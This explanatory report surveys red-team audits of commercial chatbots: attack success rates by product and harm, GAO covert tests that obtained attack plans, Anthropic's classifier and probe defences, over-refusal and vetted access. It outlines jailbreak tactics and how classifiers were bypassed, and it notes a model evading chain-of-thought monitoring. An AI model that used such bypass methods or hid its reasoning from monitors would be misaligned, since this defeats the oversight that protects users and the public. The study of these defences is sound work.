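The attacks succeeded in 145 of the 420 conversations, or 35%. That average is close to the result for only one of the seven systems. The researchers published percentages for each language, which convert to these counts:

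| System | Model that answered | English, of 30 | French, of 30 | Total, of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | Gemini 3.5 Flash or 3.1 Flash Lite | 21 | 19 | 40 (67%) |
| Gemini API | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23 | 14 | 37 (62%) |
| ChatGPT API | GPT-5.3-chat | 20 | 17 | 37 (62%) |
| ChatGPT app | GPT-5.3-mini, occasionally GPT-5.5 | 10 | 13 | 23 (38%) |
| Claude app | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 1 | 4 (7%) |
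| Meta AI app | a Llama model, version unknown | 3 | 0 | 3 (5%) |
| Claude API | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 (2%) |

An app usually has more safeguards than an API, so it should resist harmful requests better. ChatGPT's app did better than its API by 14 conversations out of 60. If the conversations were independent, a gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance. But the app mostly used a smaller model than the one tested through the API, so the gap could come from the app's safeguards, the different model or both.

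For Gemini and Claude, the app and the API gave similar results. Gemini's model was already easy to break, and its app added no visible protection. Claude failed only once through the API, which left its app almost nothing to improve. Claude's app failed four times, but these failures are too few to show that it is weaker than the API.

#### What Meta's low rate measures

Meta AI's app looks about as resistant as Claude's, but for a different reason. Steel and colleagues report that it cut off 87% of the conversations (about 52 of 60) at the harmless opening messages, before the attacker had asked for anything dangerous. The app gave harmful help in three of the roughly eight conversations that continued.

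The test also ended as soon as Meta's app blocked a conversation. A real user could start again with a different opening, and the audit does not show how often that would work. The app may also block innocent questions on these topics, so Meta's 5% reflects some over-refusal as well as resistance. Claude's low rate, by contrast, came mainly from the model's own refusals.

#### Different harms in the same app

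ChatGPT's app resisted harmful requests better than its API did, mainly on self-harm, hatred, violence and terrorism. Across those four categories, the app complied in 13 of 48 attempts and the API in 25 of 48. The app complied in all six attempts to get help with intimate deepfakes and in four of six attempts to get bullying messages, while the API complied in all 12 attempts in these two categories.

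The Claude app failed on four of six deepfake requests and on none in any other category. Meta's app failed on two of six deepfake requests. Deepfakes were the weakest category for several products, even though Bill C-34 treats intimate images as one of the most urgent harms, with a duty to remove them within 24 hours.

How easily a product complies with a harmful request does not show how much damage its answer could do. The researchers asked for help finding and using deepfake tools, not for the images themselves. They judged that these answers and the bullying messages had limited practical use. Some of the self-harm content was easier to act on, although the products gave it less often.

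Chatbots also have a safeguard specific to self-harm, which is to refer the user to a crisis service. A referral appeared in 49 of the 84 self-harm conversations, but in three of those 49 the system also gave harmful content. Steel and colleagues found fewer jailbreaks where a referral had appeared. However, a test based only on the presence of a hotline number would have passed all 49 conversations, including the three with harmful content.

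#### A new version can move the weak points

Google released a new version of its Flash model during the audit, so the researchers repeated all 60 API conversations on it. The overall attack success rate changed little (58% for Gemini 3 Flash and 62% for Gemini 3.5 Flash), but the results for individual harms changed much more.

| Harm | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
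| Bullying of children | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Terrorism, in English | 4 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Intimate deepfakes | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

These rates are imprecise because there were so few attempts. Still, a change as large as the one for bullying would happen by chance only about 1.5% of the time if the attempts were independent. A company that checked only the overall rate would have concluded that the update made no difference, when protection had improved on self-harm and become much worse on bullying.

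Even when a system had not been updated, repeating the same test often gave different results. The audit made three attempts at each of 140 combinations of system, language and harmful aim. In 27% of the combinations, some attempts succeeded and others failed. The share was 50% for Gemini, 35% for ChatGPT, 10% for Meta AI and 5% for Claude's API. Part of this variation comes from the attacking program, which wrote new messages each time.

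The audit has other weaknesses. The researchers reached the APIs through an intermediary, whose version of a service may differ from the one the developer sells directly. Only about 58% of attempted conversations were usable. The rest failed mostly because the attacking program wrote in the wrong language or revealed that it was running a test. The program also couldn't return to an earlier point in the conversation after a refusal, which some attackers do, so a more determined user might succeed more often.

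The differences between Claude and Gemini are far too large for these problems to explain. The audit cost about $42 in API fees, excluding the university's own computing, so other researchers could afford to repeat it on newer versions.

### One message or a conversation

Many safety tests send one message and grade one answer. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested 15 commercial models with both single messages and longer conversations to find out what such tests miss. Conley and Chang work at Cisco, which sells AI security products and so benefits if customers doubt models' built-in safeguards.

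In the single-message test, Cisco sent 2,006 adversarial prompts to each model. In the second test, the attacker could adapt over several turns, for instance by reframing a refused request or escalating gradually. Cisco ran 6,986 of these attacks in total. The models were current or recent when it published the results in May 2026, but OpenAI and Anthropic have since released several newer ones.

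The table shows the attack success rate, here the share of attacks that succeeded, for three of the models. The last column uses the formula for repeated tries to calculate how many independent single messages would produce the same success rate as a conversation, if each message had the average chance of working.

| Model | Single message | Conversation | Equivalent number of single messages |
|---|---|---|---|
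| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | 10.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | 6.6 |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 look almost equally resistant to single-message attacks, but in conversations, attacks succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4 as against Claude Opus 4.5. A company choosing between them for a customer service chatbot would learn more from the conversation test, because its users can reply to a refusal.

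Judging by the last column, repetition could account for much of the increase, although it would take more tries than the table shows because some requests are much harder than others. The two tests also used different sets of attacks, so conversation length can't account for the whole increase.

Longer conversations did not always help the attacker. Attacks on all three of Amazon's Nova models succeeded less often in conversations than with single messages, and for Nova Lite the success rate was 34.74 percentage points lower. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate for single messages, but Nova 2 Lite had the lowest for conversations, at 7.89%.

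Conley and Chang do not claim to have found the causes of these differences. The Nova models may be especially weak against some of the tricks in the single-message set, or they may recognise a harmful aim more easily after several messages from the attacker. The results do not fit the report's subtitle, according to which closed models "collapse" under repeated pressure. Eight of the 15 models had a gap of more than 15 points between the two tests, and some of those eight resisted the multi-message attacks better.

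A single setting also had a large effect on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, which can answer with or without first reasoning in writing. Turning reasoning on lowered attacks' success rate in conversations by 44.83 percentage points. A business that turns it off to save money or time may be removing much of the model's resistance, and its customers would have no way of knowing.

All these tests used the models through the API, without the filters and instructions that a finished product might add. The single-message failures were concentrated in hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how these companies' apps would respond to a request for help with a biological weapon.

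### Who is asking

A user who knows how to disguise a harmful request can be much more likely to get help than someone who asks the same product plainly. In FAR.AI's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted nearly all the plain requests, but many of an experienced red-teamer's jailbreaks succeeded.

The user's language can also matter. In the Canadian audit, attacks on Gemini's API succeeded in 77% of the English conversations and 47% of the French ones. Steel and colleagues had expected more attacks to succeed in French, because earlier research had found large differences between languages and because developers may tune their filters mainly for English. ChatGPT's app was slightly weaker in French, but the difference could be due to chance. Gemini's previous version was about equally weak in both languages, so French speakers can't count on the extra protection lasting.

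Developers also try to give children more protection, which requires knowing which users are children. None of the four products in the audit verified users' ages at sign-up. OpenAI and Meta use signs such as account activity to estimate whether someone is under 18. Anthropic admits only adults to its app and asks for proof of age if it suspects a user is younger. None of the companies has published how often these judgements are wrong. The audit did not test accounts registered to teenagers, so its success rates apply to adult accounts.

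#### The US government's covert tests

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested what a malicious user could get from ordinary commercial products. It did not tell the companies in advance. Senator Maggie Hassan requested the study, and the GAO released the results on 18 November in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

After consulting experts, the investigators chose two scenarios: a bombing intended to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic harm. They randomly assigned two of the four most popular AI platforms as of April 2026 (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) to each scenario. They also randomly labelled the platforms A to D, so readers cannot tell which product gave which answers.

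GAO investigators got detailed information from all four platforms, in less than 12 hours each, that the GAO judged feasible to use in an attack. The safeguards responded in every test by refusing requests, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. The GAO cautions that the time can vary with the topic and the user's experience.

The GAO's twelve hours cannot be compared with the five hours the UK institute spent on biological misuse, because the institute was looking for a jailbreak it could reuse on many requests, while the GAO needed one plan from each platform. The GAO's figure also does not separate the time spent getting past safeguards from the time spent working out the plan.

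#### How the GAO checked the plans

Most studies of jailbreaks check whether an answer is specific and convincing but not whether it is correct. The GAO, by contrast, worked with experts to decide which parts of the models' attack plans it could safely check, then used research, surveillance and interviews to verify them. The experts included the bomb squad commander of a fire department in a major metropolitan area, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

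Visits to some of the sites also turned up mistakes. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reported for the Associated Press that one platform had put roads in the wrong places and that high walls at another site would have made the targets hard to see. An attacker who visited the site could notice such errors and ask for a revised plan, but technical mistakes would be harder for a beginner to catch.

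These checks make the GAO's judgement of success stronger than an automatic grader's, but they cannot show that an attack would have worked, because nobody built a device or carried out a plan. "Feasible" here means that investigators and experts considered the information good enough to use.

#### What the companies replied

Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. It said it took the finding seriously but could not verify it. Google replied that the GAO had tested earlier models and that the company was continuing to improve them. Mascaro reported that OpenAI acknowledged that work remained and that SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release.

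All four companies told the GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests, according to ABC News. The GAO removed information about the models from its report to prevent misuse, though it shared its findings with the companies on request. Without the model versions and methods, outsiders cannot repeat the tests on the new products to check whether they have improved.

#### What four tests can establish

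The GAO investigators tested each platform only once, as ABC News noted. One success proves that a platform can fail, but it is very little evidence of how often. With 95% confidence, one success in one session rules out only success rates below 5% for sessions like the GAO's, so a platform that resisted nine such sessions out of ten could still have failed this one.

The four results together are more informative. If the sessions were independent and all had the same chance of success, four successes out of four would have a probability of p⁴. Setting this equal to 5% gives

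p = 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 47%

so the chance was probably at least about one in two. The same limit holds for the average of the four chances if the platforms differed. Investigators like these can therefore expect to succeed quite often with popular products of that period, on these two kinds of request. The tests cannot rank the platforms, and they do not show whether a bombing or an attack on the grid was easier to plan.

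It is also unclear how much the platforms added to what the investigators could have found on their own. The summary page for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that the information "wasn't new" but says that the platforms turned it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. The page doesn't mention any test in which someone attempted the same task with an ordinary search engine, or explain how the agency arrived at "weeks or months". The tests are good evidence that the safeguards could be bypassed, but much weaker evidence of uplift.

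### How to state a claim of resistance

A useful claim about resistance needs seven details besides the result: the model version, the product, the harm, the attacker, the attacker's budget, the grader and the date. They fit into a short template:

*In [date], [attacker], with a budget of [messages, hours or money], tried to get [kind of harmful help] from [product] running [model version]. The attack succeeded in [number] of [number] attempts, or took [time or cost]. [Grader] decided what counted as success.*

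For ChatGPT's app in the Canadian audit, the completed version reads:

*In May and June 2026, an automated attacker, with a budget of 20 turns per conversation, tried to get help with six categories of harm from ChatGPT's free app, running mostly GPT-5.3-mini. The attack succeeded in 23 of 60 conversations. A language model using the StrongREJECT formula decided what counted as success.*

The table sets the same details beside those for two other tests.

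| Detail | Canadian audit, ChatGPT app | GAO, Platform A | UK institute, biological misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Mostly GPT-5.3-mini | Not public | Not public |
| Product | Free consumer app | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok | Not public |
| Harm | Six categories from Bill C-34 | Planning a bombing | Biological misuse |
| Attacker | Language model that adapts to answers | Investigators using common techniques | Specialist red team |
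| Budget or effort | Up to 20 turns per conversation | Under 12 hours | About 5 hours |
| Grader | Language model with a scoring formula | Investigators, with expert advice and site checks | The institute's team |
| Date | May–June 2026 | Spring 2026 | Reported December 2025 |
| Result | 23 successes in 60 conversations | Feasible plan in the only test | Jailbreak found |

The missing details limit how readers can use a result. Google told the GAO that its models have improved since the tests, but readers can't assess that claim without knowing which Gemini model the investigators used and whether it was one of the two models that helped to plan a bombing. The UK institute's five-hour figure may apply to a product that has since changed or disappeared.

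Any description of a model's resistance should name the harm as specifically as the data allow. In the Canadian results, ChatGPT's app resisted 62% of attacks overall, but someone worried about intimate deepfakes would need to know that it resisted none of the six attempts to create them.

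## What classifiers and account monitoring add, and what they cost

Besides training commercial chat models to refuse harmful requests, companies run separate programs that screen messages and answers, and they suspend accounts that look suspicious. In Anthropic's tests, screening programs stopped most of the attacks that refusal training had let through. These programs also block some honest users, and they protect only the products a company runs them on.

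### What each safeguard checks

An input classifier judges a request without seeing the answer. An output classifier can check the answer itself, but chat products display text as the model writes it, so the classifier has to run before the answer is complete. After each token, it estimates the chance that the complete answer will be harmful, and the service cuts off the text if the estimate exceeds a set threshold. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also more harmless answers.

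Other monitors read the model's chain of thought, which may state what the user really wants from a disguised request. These monitors work only if the written reasoning is candid. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. The model sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI told it to. Those tests concerned misbehaviour by the model rather than by users, but less candid reasoning would probably weaken monitoring for user misuse too.

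A probe is a simple classifier that works on the model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading and writing. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

chance of harm = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

The a's are activations, the w's and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on Google's open model Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

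Account suspensions limit the number of attempts an attacker gets. If an attack works on 1% of independent tries, the attacker needs 459 tries for a 99% chance of success. If the company suspends each account after 20 suspicious messages, one account gives the attacker only an 18% chance, and reaching 99% takes 23 accounts. Opening 23 accounts is a minor nuisance if each requires only an email address, but a serious obstacle if each requires an identity check. According to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic removes users who consistently try to jailbreak Claude.

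Companies also look for jailbreaks outside their own products. In a May 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic said it pays contractors to monitor public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked passwords. It can then update its classifiers. When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 in July 2026, its new classifier blocked the jailbreak that led to the US restrictions in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure covers one known technique, so it doesn't measure the product's overall resistance.

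### When layers multiply protection

Suppose a product has three layers, any of which can block an attack, and each misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share of attacks that gets past all three is

10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1%

Now suppose that 5% of attacks look so innocent that they fool every layer, and that the layers fail independently on the rest. Each layer still misses 10% overall, which means it misses about 5.3% of the less convincing attacks. The share that gets past all three is

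5% + 95% × (5.3%)³ ≈ 5%

Fifty times as many attacks now succeed, although each layer performs as well as before. Testing the layers separately would not reveal any difference between the two products. An attacker who finds one of the attacks in the 5% can also reuse it, so the real difference may be larger.

Layers tend to fail together because they have much in common. A company often builds its classifiers from its own language models, which may misread a disguised request in the same way as the model they protect. It may also train several classifiers on the same examples, so they can all miss a kind of harm that the examples leave out. If a person lies convincingly about why they need information, both the question and the answer look legitimate.

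Sometimes one layer makes up for another's failure. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio tested several configurations of OpenAI's model for its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With the biology classifiers turned off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. All the versions with full production safeguards refused. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied a corrected model that refused every request in the test even without the classifiers. Testing only the finished product would have missed the failure and left the product with one fewer layer of protection than OpenAI believed it had.

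### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

The most detailed public evidence on classifiers comes from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what a classifier should allow and block. Its chemistry rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry and the properties of household products, but block help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals.

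A language model without refusal training wrote requests covering every category on the list, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers then had software translate and reword these examples and present some of them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also added harmless conversations from contractors to teach the classifiers what ordinary use looks like. If a new threat appears, the developer can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

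#### The red-teaming programme

The researchers first tested a strict prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for one. About 183 took an active part, and the researchers estimate that these participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a plausible range of roughly 3,200 to 7,400.

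None of the 113 submitted reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave, though nine answered more than six at that level. No report matched the unguarded model's full detail on more than five questions. Many of the best-scoring reports had exploited the grading, for instance by getting the model to give long answers that earned points through volume.

One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error. The service had continued to show up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged the text as harmful. Protection therefore depends on how quickly the service acts on the classifier's flags, as well as on how accurate the classifier is.

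The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it far too strict for real use. The thousands of hours of failed attacks are therefore evidence that classifiers can resist determined people if it doesn't matter how many ordinary requests they refuse.

Sharma and colleagues also replayed a tenth of the programme's prompts to see what each layer contributed. The attack success rate, here the share of prompts that got harmful detail, was 16% with no safeguards, 14% with refusal training, 2% with an input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. Refusal training stopped an eighth of the attacks that worked on the unguarded model, the input classifier stopped six-sevenths of the rest, and the output classifier stopped three-quarters of what remained. Each layer was tested on top of the earlier ones, so it might perform differently alone. The success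 rate was low even without safeguards, probably because many participants had reworded the questions until they no longer asked for anything very harmful.

#### A version that customers could use

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a practical version of the system that uses smaller classifiers, has many more rules about what to allow, and covers only chemical weapons. In a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against Claude with refusal training alone and 4.4% succeeded with the classifiers added. The list of attacks was fixed, so the 4.4% doesn't measure how often people would succeed if they adapted after being blocked.

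In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, too few to rule out chance. Computing costs rose by 23.7%. The improved method refused more traffic, about 1.74%, when the researchers applied it to the full range of weapons from the first programme.

Anthropic then challenged the public to break a system with these classifiers. In February 2025, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

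The challenge was in some ways easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was good enough, which someone planning an attack could learn only by trying out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a real product it could have responded to what it observed. Still, the result shows that members of the public can break a system within a week even when it blocks over 95% of a large set of known attacks.

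### The second generation

Further testing found two families of attack that exploited the fact that the classifiers examined questions and answers separately. These attacks usually made the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with another. Cunningham and colleagues were not much reassured, because the gap between the two results suggested that attackers could find methods that weakened the model less.

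They first replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the question. This was harder to fool but needed 50% more computing. To save money, they then built a cascade, in which a small classifier screens everything and passes about 10% of traffic to a larger one for a decision. In the final version, a probe on the model's activations does the first screening and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. The decision then combines the scores of the probe and the larger classifier.

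A cascade saves computing but doesn't add protection the way independent blocking layers do. If the first stage doesn't flag an attack, the second never checks it. If each of two stages independently flags 90% of attacks, the cascade blocks only 81%, fewer than either stage would alone. Developers therefore set the first stage to flag readily. They can do this because a flag at that stage leads to a closer check rather than a refusal.

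The table compares the four systems. A "serious weakness" is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Red-team attempts | Serious weaknesses found | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
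| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and well supported. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4. The improvement in resistance is less certain. At the first system's rate, testers would have found 3.7 serious weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, but they would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The questions, payments and guarded models also changed between tests.

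Anthropic reports that refusals of harmless requests fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% figure comes from the 2025 paper. The table's version of the old design refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the drop from that figure is about a third. The cascade without a probe refused less than the final system.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system and found no universal jailbreak. They found only one serious weakness, which took 30 hours to find. Paid participants had also failed to find a universal jailbreak for the earlier cascade, but experts outside the programme later found several, using automated tools and a lot of effort. One group's failure to find a jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that a more skilled group would also fail.

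The study also measured whether layers fail on the same conversations. Across about 7,000 recorded jailbreak conversations, the scores of the probe and a separate classifier were less closely correlated than those of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, even though all of them were trained on similar data. A developer with a limited budget may therefore gain more from adding a different kind of monitor than from adding another of the same kind. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

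### How the companies combine their layers

Cunningham and colleagues describe the first stage in the systems OpenAI launched in 2025, including ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on the web, as a fast topic filter like the one on GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of a jailbreak instead. A topic filter sends even honest biologists' questions for a closer check, which takes more computing but need not block anyone. It can also catch a dangerous question that contains no obvious trick. Neither company has published a test of both designs against the same attackers.

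OpenAI has since added more layers, including classifiers that monitor activations, introduced with GPT-5.6. The system card for GPT-6 Astra also describes "safety context", which combines warning signs from several conversations. OpenAI tested it on conversations about self-harm and violence, where often no single message reveals what the user intends.

Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 shows that cyber classifiers can make a model less useful. Mythos 5, the unrestricted version, scored far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on tests such as writing programs that exploit software flaws. Fable 5 has the same underlying model but scored about the same as Opus 4.8. Anthropic explains that the classifiers detected the cyber tasks and passed them to Opus 4.8. These were ordinary benchmark tasks, so the result shows that the classifiers catch undisguised work but is weaker evidence about jailbreaks. Fable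 5's successor, Fable 5.1, has safeguards for the same range of risky exchanges, but Anthropic now lets it look for vulnerabilities in source code.

Google's protection appears to vary more by field. In FAR.AI's tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, blocking in advance focused mainly on biology, and universal jailbreaks worked in the other fields. Timm and colleagues recommend that developers screen inputs, reasoning and outputs, using both text and activations. They argue that companies with weak results could fix many of the problems with publicly described methods that their competitors already use.

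### Why a small error rate blocks many honest users

Harmful requests are probably a tiny share of all the messages a popular product receives. Suppose the share is 1 in 100,000, and a classifier wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate requests. For each harmful request there are 99,999 legitimate ones, so

legitimate requests blocked per harmful request = 99,999 × 0.1% ≈ 100

If about one request in 100,000 is harmful, a classifier that catches every harmful request but also blocks 0.1% of harmless ones would be wrong in about 99% of its blocks. Halving the false-positive rate to 0.05%, the level of Anthropic's latest published system, would still leave about 50 mistaken blocks for every harmful request.

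For this reason, a single flag is poor evidence against a user, so companies look for repeated ones. If mistakes were independent, an honest person who sent 100 messages would have a 9.5% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once, and only about a 0.015% chance of being wrongly flagged three or more times. But mistakes are not independent, because the same legitimate work can trigger them repeatedly. A virologist who asks about viruses every day can collect flags as quickly as an attacker.

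The average false-positive rate also doesn't show which users are wrongly blocked most often. If 1% of all requests concern biology and a classifier wrongly blocks a tenth of those and nothing else, its overall false-positive rate is about 0.1%. A biologist would have one question in ten blocked, though most customers would never notice. Sharma and colleagues found that even their practical classifiers affected chemistry questions more noticeably than general traffic.

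Over-refusal is an old problem for models as well as classifiers. In 2023 Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that look like harmful ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Some models of the time refused many of them. Better training can teach a model that such a question is harmless, but it is much harder to find a rule for a request that could help someone make either a vaccine or a weapon.

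Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a commentary from the model's launch in June 2026, called Claude Fable 5's biology and cyber filters "quite sensitive" and potentially frustrating. It quotes Anthropic's early finding that more than 95% of sessions ran without any switch to a weaker model. Up to one session in 20 therefore switched, and the share must have been far higher for people who work in biology, because Anthropic had blocked almost all questions on the subject.

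In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with help from outside experts and retrained it, which cut biology-related switches to a weaker model, Opus 5, by about 85% in its tests. Patients who want help with lab results and doctors with clinical questions should benefit most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic had judged that refining the classifier before launch would delay the model by weeks or months.

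OpenAI has the same difficulty, and its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* concedes that the company's standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". Neither company says how many scientists it has blocked or how much work they lost, so outsiders can't weigh this disruption against the attacks prevented.

When a safeguard blocks a request by mistake, a user who gets an answer from a slightly weaker model is harmed less than one who gets a refusal, and much less than one who loses their account. A company that offers a good substitute can therefore set a stricter threshold without doing more harm to honest customers.

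### Access for vetted users

Trusted access relies on information from outside the conversation. The company checks who a person is and where they work, then gives them a version of the model with fewer restrictions. In 2025 Anthropic already exempted some customers from its classifiers after staff examined their organisation, their compliance with its policies and their information security.

These programmes have since grown. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to several Claude models, including Mythos, with safeguards that allow more biology work. In September 2026, the newer Mythos 5.1 was available only to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for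 life-science research, lists trust-based access among the model's safeguards.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes a similar approach for specialised biology software. It suggests rating each tool's risk and asking users for stronger proof of legitimacy as the risk rises. Developers would offer the tools through an API so that they could oversee how people use them. NTI says each group of developers will still have to work out the details.

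Vetting shifts some of the burden of over-refusal onto people who are hard to vet. OpenAI's programme is for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls. A university with a compliance office can meet such conditions more easily than an independent researcher or a small public health laboratory. Vetting also makes approved accounts valuable targets, because anyone who steals an approved user's password gets the weaker safeguards. The company therefore still needs to do some monitoring of trusted users and be able to withdraw their access quickly.

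### What the layers cannot cover

Classifiers protect only against the harms their developers choose to include. Anthropic told TIME in 2025 that it was trying to block only the most pernicious kinds of misuse.

Each company also monitors only its own service, so if someone divides a project among chat models from three companies, each company sees only part of the evidence.

The biggest gap in these protections is open-weight models. Classifiers, activation monitors and account reviews all run on the provider's computers, but a person who downloads the weights runs the model on their own machine, where nobody else sees their requests and there is no account to suspend. The developer may publish a classifier with the model, but the user can leave it out. The refusals trained into the weights offer little help, because users can remove them cheaply.

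A business that runs an open-weight model for its customers can add every layer described here, but those layers protect only its own service. Anyone else can run the same weights without safeguards. When someone finds a jailbreak for a hosted model, the provider can retrain a classifier and deploy it for all users within days, but a developer cannot repair or recall downloaded copies. The main protection that remains after download is the model's lack of dangerous knowledge, which the developer has to ensure before publishing the weights.

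## Whether any model could be safe against every determined user

Red teams have got past refusal training, classifiers and combinations of the two. Some people conclude only that nobody has shown any current model to be safe against every determined user, while others draw the stronger conclusion that no useful model ever could be.

The evidence for the modest claim is strong. By December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that evades deployed classifiers almost perfectly. But no number of successful attacks can establish the ambitious claim, because it also covers models that nobody has built yet. Similarly, every attempt to fly a powered aeroplane had failed by 1900, but that didn't show powered flight was impossible. The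 ambitious claim needs an argument that applies to all possible models, and researchers have offered several.

### What the GAO and NIST assert

The GAO's *Malicious Use of Generative AI* (2025), a short briefing in its Science & Tech Spotlight series, finds that no current system is immune to misuse. It also reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards, and others have found that no AI system of any kind can be fully secured.

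The GAO's reasons are that generative AI cannot easily distinguish harmless requests from malicious ones and that attackers have many creative techniques. These are good grounds for the modest claim but weaker grounds for the ambitious one, because something that is not easy today may become possible. The GAO's later covert tests of four platforms also support the modest claim. The GAO labels the briefing "not an audit product" and expects to revise it as the science advances.

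NIST published voluntary guidelines on attacks against AI in January 2024, and its news release described the known defences as incomplete at best. Apostol Vassilev, one of the researchers behind the guidelines, spoke of "theoretical problems with securing AI algorithms that simply haven't been solved yet", which leaves open whether they can be solved.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the revised guidelines by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, is the only outside work that the GAO briefing lists as a reference. Davies of the UK institute co-wrote it. The three bodies therefore draw partly on the same experts, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate investigations would be.

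### More inputs than anyone can test

Testing can't prove that a model is safe against every user, because there are too many possible messages to try. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible messages of exactly 100 tokens. Trying a billion every second since the Big Bang would have covered about 4 × 10²⁶ of them. Most possible messages are gibberish, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to test. Failed attacks can therefore only put an upper limit on the share of inputs that get past the guardrails, and that limit applies only to inputs chosen in the same way as those tested.

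Testing cannot prove a model safe, but there are other kinds of proof. Mathematicians can prove that the sum of two even numbers is always even without checking every pair. For chat models, however, nobody knows how to define "gives harmful help" as a mathematical property of a network with billions of weights, let alone prove that the network lacks it. Future work might close this gap.

A sufficiently limited product can already be proven safe in principle. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that accepts only approved requests and returns only approved answers. Its provider could check every combination in advance, though the number of combinations might make this impractical. Such a system would be little more than a large lookup table. Since safe systems can exist, the dispute is about how useful they can be.

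### Behaviour that is rare but still possible

Safety training makes harmful answers rare. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain assumptions this is not enough, because some input will bring out any bad behaviour that the model retains. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

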